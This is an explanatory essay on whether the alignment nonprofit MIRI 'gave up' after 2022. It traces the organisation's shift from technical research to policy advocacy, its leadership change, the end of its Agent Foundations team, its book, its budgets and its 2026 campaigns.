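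Bensinger had said much the same later in 2022, when he described Yudkowsky and Soares as "discouraged". As he understood it, their main problem was that some of MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly for them to expect it to matter before AGI arrived. He added that a critical mass of MIRI's research leaders also held this view, in a group that included other people but gave a lot of weight to those two. According to the colleague who had corrected Raemon, other MIRI researchers were more optimistic about some of the technical work.

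### Having no plan

In a separate discussion, somebody asked about MIRI's current plan, and an employee replied that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment. The employee had taken advice from colleagues but was not speaking for them. The reply cites "AGI Ruin", so it dates from June 2022 or later.

In place of a plan, the employee described two thresholds. If an idea offered even "a tiny scrap of hope" and still needed money, MIRI would make sure somebody funded it, whether at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea offered significant hope, the employee expected MIRI to put everything into it, as it had with the research of 2017 to 2020. Several ideas met the lower threshold, but none met the higher one. One reader replied that a small group not trying to build AGI didn't need a plan the way an AI company does. Another asked whether all MIRI's researchers really shared Yudkowsky's and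 Soares's views, but then remembered that Soares was in charge.

The colleague who had corrected Raemon said people were confusing not knowing what to do with refusing to act. According to the colleague, MIRI didn't know what to do but would "jump on" a good idea that it could help with. The colleague complained that critics could reasonably have called MIRI adrift but had instead chosen the one accusation that was definitely untrue.

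Another commenter remarked that an organisation in this position is normally expected to do random busywork, such as holding meetings, to show that it isn't lazy. The colleague thought this silly when MIRI had plenty of useful things to do, even if each would probably achieve little. MIRI knew of actions worth trying but lacked a strategy with an appreciable chance of saving the world. The more promising long shots were hard to prepare for as a group because they differed so much, and many depended on MIRI's current understanding being wrong.

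A comment elsewhere in the thread made a similar point with an analogy. GiveDirectly is a charity that sends cash to poor people. If it paused most of its payments after finding that they weren't reaching people cost-effectively, and began to look for a better method, it would not have given up on relieving poverty. The analogy counts against (a), and it overstates MIRI's pause, since some of MIRI's researchers had carried on. But donors would still want to know about the pause, and the longer it lasted, the less the charity's intentions would reassure them.

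The admission deserves more trust than the promise. A nonprofit that depends on donors has little reason to say it lacks a plan unless that's true. Its staff have a strong incentive to say they would seize a good opportunity, and outsiders couldn't test this while no idea met MIRI's higher threshold. MIRI's approach to hiring offered some evidence for the promise. In 2022 Bensinger said MIRI wanted people with promising new alignment ideas, as well as executives who could run large projects mostly on their own. But he suggested that other applicants try Redwood Research, which needed engineers much more than MIRI did. MIRI had been recruiting software engineers itself during the 2017 push.

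### The beliefs behind the "gave up" reading

A MIRI employee argued under Raemon's post that the "gave up" reading was obviously wrong because it required "like four false things at once", and listed seven such things.

| What a reader would have to believe | Claim at issue |
|---|---|
| "Dignity" doesn't mean working to reduce the risk | (a) |
| The title is serious, or Yudkowsky is the whole of MIRI | (a) and partly (b) |
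| MIRI's staff wrote their recent posts for fun | (a) |
| People with a high p(doom), or who are sad or burnt out, stop trying | (a) |
| MIRI does very little technical research | (b) |
| MIRI isn't looking for useful work and wouldn't take it up | (a) |
| MIRI has a different spirit, and was more hopeful in 2017 than it really was | (a) and partly (d) |

The corrections make a strong case against (a), especially the first and third, which anyone could check against what MIRI had published. They do not refute (d). The fourth assumes that people may keep working with little hope, and the seventh adds only that MIRI had long been pessimistic. None of them addresses (c), which other staff had accepted.

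On (b), the employee said MIRI had been doing "a lot less" research in 2014. The critic remembered 2013 to 2016 as MIRI's most productive years, but was judging by publications. Neither gave staff numbers or working hours for 2014, so readers couldn't tell who was right.

A reader also doesn't need to hold all seven beliefs at once. Someone who knew that MIRI had called its main programme a failure in December 2020, and had seen little technical work since, could conclude that it had stopped doing research even if they understood "dignity" correctly. They would have made only one mistake, and MIRI's secrecy would have made it hard to avoid.

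The employee's one hesitation was that MIRI might have "given up" in a "very nonstandard meaning" of the phrase, such as having no strategy that the organisation particularly believed in and being pessimistic about finding one. Bensinger had already said in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no new research direction they wanted to make MIRI's focus, so the first half of that meaning was close to how MIRI had described itself.

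## What MIRI did from 2023 to 2026

In comments on Raemon's February 2023 post, MIRI's staff said they would pursue a good enough idea if one came along. That year MIRI took up a non-technical idea, warning the public that AI could kill everyone and asking governments to stop anyone from building AI smarter than people.

### Going public

MIRI had long been wary of publicity. Many people there thought that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite others and make them build it faster, Gretta Duleba wrote in a comment on MIRI (2023), an announcement of new leadership. Duleba had joined that year to run communications. By 2023, many of her colleagues thought AI had attracted too much attention for silence to help.

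A staff member recalled that by late December 2022 MIRI had joined public calls to stop building towards AGI, but mostly on principle and "for lack of any better ideas" than sharing its long-standing views. Most of its optimism about policy came in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation.

Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023, and in March *TIME* published his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models, under an international agreement that governments would enforce. According to MIRI, the article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week.

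Yudkowsky also wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and for the second time in a year, his striking wording distracted readers from his argument. When one reader suggested that the wording had made his point easier to attack, Duleba, who had helped edit the draft before joining MIRI, agreed that it was a mistake and said MIRI hadn't anticipated how people would take it.

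### A change at the top

In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority, at least for the foreseeable future". Malo Bourgon, who had run its daily operations for years, had replaced Soares as its most senior executive. A trial of this change had begun in February, the month of Raemon's post. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board because his views already strongly influenced MIRI's strategy.

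In their accounts of the handover, Soares and Bourgon both confirmed the gloom that readers had sensed. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, hadn't seen many hopeful paths, though public awareness of AI had improved things somewhat. Bourgon said Soares and Yudkowsky "wear their despair on their sleeve", which had been hard on an organisation that Soares ran and Yudkowsky had founded.

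But MIRI was still paying for research. The board gave Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky separate research budgets, on top of what MIRI funded as a whole, because they disagreed about which technical directions were most promising. MIRI also hired a research manager, Lisa Thiergart, to develop a new research strategy and expand its teams. It had about $20 million in reserve, so it wasn't dropping research for lack of money.

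### Why policy came first

Bourgon explained the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI now had three objectives:

- policy, meaning work to make it likelier that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI
- communications, mainly in support of the policy work
- research, both on alignment and in support of the other two

He expected policy and communications to take priority over research. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or impose a halt later.

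MIRI had previously put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were obvious. Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking those present for their p(doom).

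Bourgon wrote that MIRI's new plan, policy efforts, seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. This is close to the advice in the Death with Dignity post to do whatever adds most to a small chance of survival. His comparison also supports MIRI's account that it had moved its effort to where it might do more good.

Thiergart disagreed with the choice, and Bourgon included her dissent in his post. She accepted that MIRI could help with a push for regulation in the short term, but thought it had a greater advantage in research. She wanted technical work that would support safety standards and persuade government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. She thought such technical arguments were scarcer than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

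Other critics questioned the pessimism itself. One commenter estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The commenter compared them to physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Another commenter recalled arguing with MIRI in 2011, when it seemed overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and thought it was now probably overconfident about how hard alignment was.

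The accusation of giving up also returned, but it now concerned MIRI's attempt to solve alignment rather than its wish to prevent extinction. One commenter wrote that MIRI's "giving up" had severely demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Another replied that they had also found it demoralising, but didn't begrudge MIRI the decision after five to ten years of serious effort. In this narrower sense, the accusation was much easier to defend than it had been in February 2023.

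### The end of support for Agent Foundations

In January 2024 Bourgon still planned to expand the research team. Later that year, MIRI (2024) described the change more firmly, as a pivot to policy, communications and technical governance "over technical alignment research". Technical governance is research on how governments could control AI, for example by monitoring the chips that companies use to train it.

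MIRI next ended its longest-running research programme, Agent Foundations. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (14 June 2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time because AI was advancing so fast. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

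MIRI called this "parting ways". In August, abramdemski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then abramdemski had been out of a job for a little over a month, and had lost much of the year's research time to discussions about the decision and then to applications for grants and jobs. MIRI's wording makes the separation sound more mutual than this account suggests.

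MIRI's leaders objected to the pace of the work, as they had in 2022, but didn't reject it as bad research. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, giving a personal opinion, still called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time.

Critics saw a contradiction in asking the world to pause AI while dropping research that would make use of the pause. One commenter asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host work on problems that somebody would eventually have to solve. The commenter also wondered whether an organisation seeking to ban research into machine intelligence should still be called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The employee was glad Agent Foundations research existed, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it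 themselves.

Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason to give such research a low priority. They thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence, but should first enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. They wanted a pause for this purpose. But this plan doesn't fully answer the critic, who pointed out that those smarter people would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

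The team's departure also had defenders. One person drafted an open letter against it, but after speaking to the researchers concluded that they would be better off in an organisation devoted to their work, with its own money and agenda, than in one that had lost hope in that work. An attempt to set up such an organisation for several of them attracted relatively little funding.

In February 2023, staff correctly told Raemon that Agent Foundations had never stopped. Less than seventeen months later, it had stopped at MIRI, so their correction was a poor guide to where MIRI was heading.

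### The book and the budget

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Some reviewers called it essential, and others dismissed it.

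The book is as frightening as the Death with Dignity post but less hopeless. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that "survival is unattainable". In 2025 he and Soares wrote that the default outcome was lethal but "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody had built a superintelligence yet and people could still prevent it. The earlier post was partly tongue-in-cheek and the book was meant to rouse readers to act, so the contrast may exaggerate how much their private forecasts had changed. But the plan had clearly changed from hoping for a technical surprise to asking people to stop trying to build superintelligence.

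MIRI's technical governance team worked on what stopping would involve. It helped write a draft treaty for the book's website, then developed this into a draft international agreement, published in November 2025. MIRI (2026) revisited the agreement in a blog post the following May. The team also answered government consultations and took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In late 2025, Bourgon testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee.

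At the end of that year MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. It had explained in late 2024 that it hadn't needed to fundraise because of large donations in 2020 and 2021 and its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022. So the gap was partly due to MIRI doing less research, but it didn't mean that MIRI was closing down.

| Year | Spending | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | MIRI's team was at its largest |
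| 2022 | $5.4 million | Lowest year from 2019 to 2024, after MIRI scaled back |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | MIRI was hiring for its new teams |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (estimated) | Year of the book |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | MIRI planned to grow |

MIRI's spending fell by about 30% between 2020 and 2022, the year of the "Death with Dignity" post, so readers who sensed then that MIRI was shrinking were right. But it never came close to shutting down, and by 2025 it was spending nearly as much as at its peak.

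But the money was paying for different work. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reports a communications staff of about seven full-time people, including Soares and Yudkowsky. For 2026, MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research budget includes most of MIRI's governance work, so only part of it goes to alignment. MIRI described its remaining alignment work as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". It was seeking $6 million, including a matching grant of $1.6 million, and didn't know how many of its former donors would fund the new work.

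### MIRI in 2026

In 2026 MIRI expanded its public campaign. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service. The service also covers jobs, privacy and other subjects, in the hope of reaching people who don't yet worry about extinction. MIRI's governance team had six new papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. In an earlier paper, the team had compared four ways the world might govern AI and judged that only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

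MIRI writes on its website that its past efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time. It wants AI development to stop altogether until somebody has solved alignment. MIRI therefore still treats alignment as the condition for going ahead, though it now does little alignment research itself.

Its leaders were still campaigning that autumn. In September, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a LessWrong post of the same name, offering readers 1,000 free copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". MIRI's recent publications also include a statement by Aaron Scher, a governance researcher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on its behalf, and a memo collecting signs that China might cooperate on AI governance.

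All this is strong evidence that MIRI was still trying to reduce the risk from AI, but much weaker evidence that the new strategy works. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who shares many of MIRI's concerns, said there was no serious discussion in the Senate of the threat to humanity's existence. In June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and by autumn company leaders and more than a thousand employees were calling for a possible slowdown. AI systems had also been causing alarming incidents, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change in opinion was due to MIRI.

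Even sympathetic readers had doubts about MIRI's methods. Late in the year MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a video it planned to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but complained that the video never explained what superintelligence was or why it would lead to extinction. rcc argued that most people already agree that extinction is bad, so appealing to that feeling alone won't change their minds. Another reader thought the advert was fine because many people already distrust AI companies.

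### Had Yudkowsky already announced the change?

In a later EA Forum comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when he realised that alignment might be a problem. The second was in the early 2020s, when he "declared publicly" that he didn't think technical alignment work would be finished in time, and that MIRI was mostly shifting to warning the world of this rather than continuing to run workshops.

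This seems at first to contradict what Bensinger wrote in April 2022, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that "Death with Dignity" wasn't really a strategy. If Yudkowsky had publicly changed MIRI's mission, readers who took the title seriously would seem to have been right.

Both accounts can be true. Yudkowsky doesn't say which declaration he means, and the Death with Dignity post matches only half of his description. In it he announces that technical work will fail, but not that MIRI will turn to warning the world. The turn to warning the world fits 2023 better, when he wrote for *TIME* and MIRI gave research a lower priority. MIRI was still running Agent Foundations workshops in January 2023. Yudkowsky may have described several years of change as one event. He was explaining why he could change his mind without losing his job, and a sharp public change suited that point better than a gradual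 one.

Even if he meant the Death with Dignity post, its title could be a joke while its forecast was serious. Bensinger had also guessed in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Soares were putting more hope in candid discussion among people working on the problem, rather than with governments and the public. The later strategy may have grown out of that.

MIRI's own dates for the change also vary. In 2024, MIRI wrote that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. The 2025 fundraiser puts the end of its focus on technical research at about 2022, while the June 2026 newsletter dates the "strategy pivot" to 2024. These dates probably mark different stages of one slow change. They also support the critics on an important point, because MIRI began reducing its research at least two years before it had a new strategy.

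MIRI's actions from 2023 onwards can't settle what it intended in April 2022, because ChatGPT came out in between and opened political possibilities that MIRI hadn't expected. An organisation that had been waiting for an opportunity would have seized this one, but so might an organisation that had lost its sense of purpose and found a new one. Bensinger's comment from the same week is better evidence of MIRI's intentions that April than its later campaigns or Yudkowsky's recollection.
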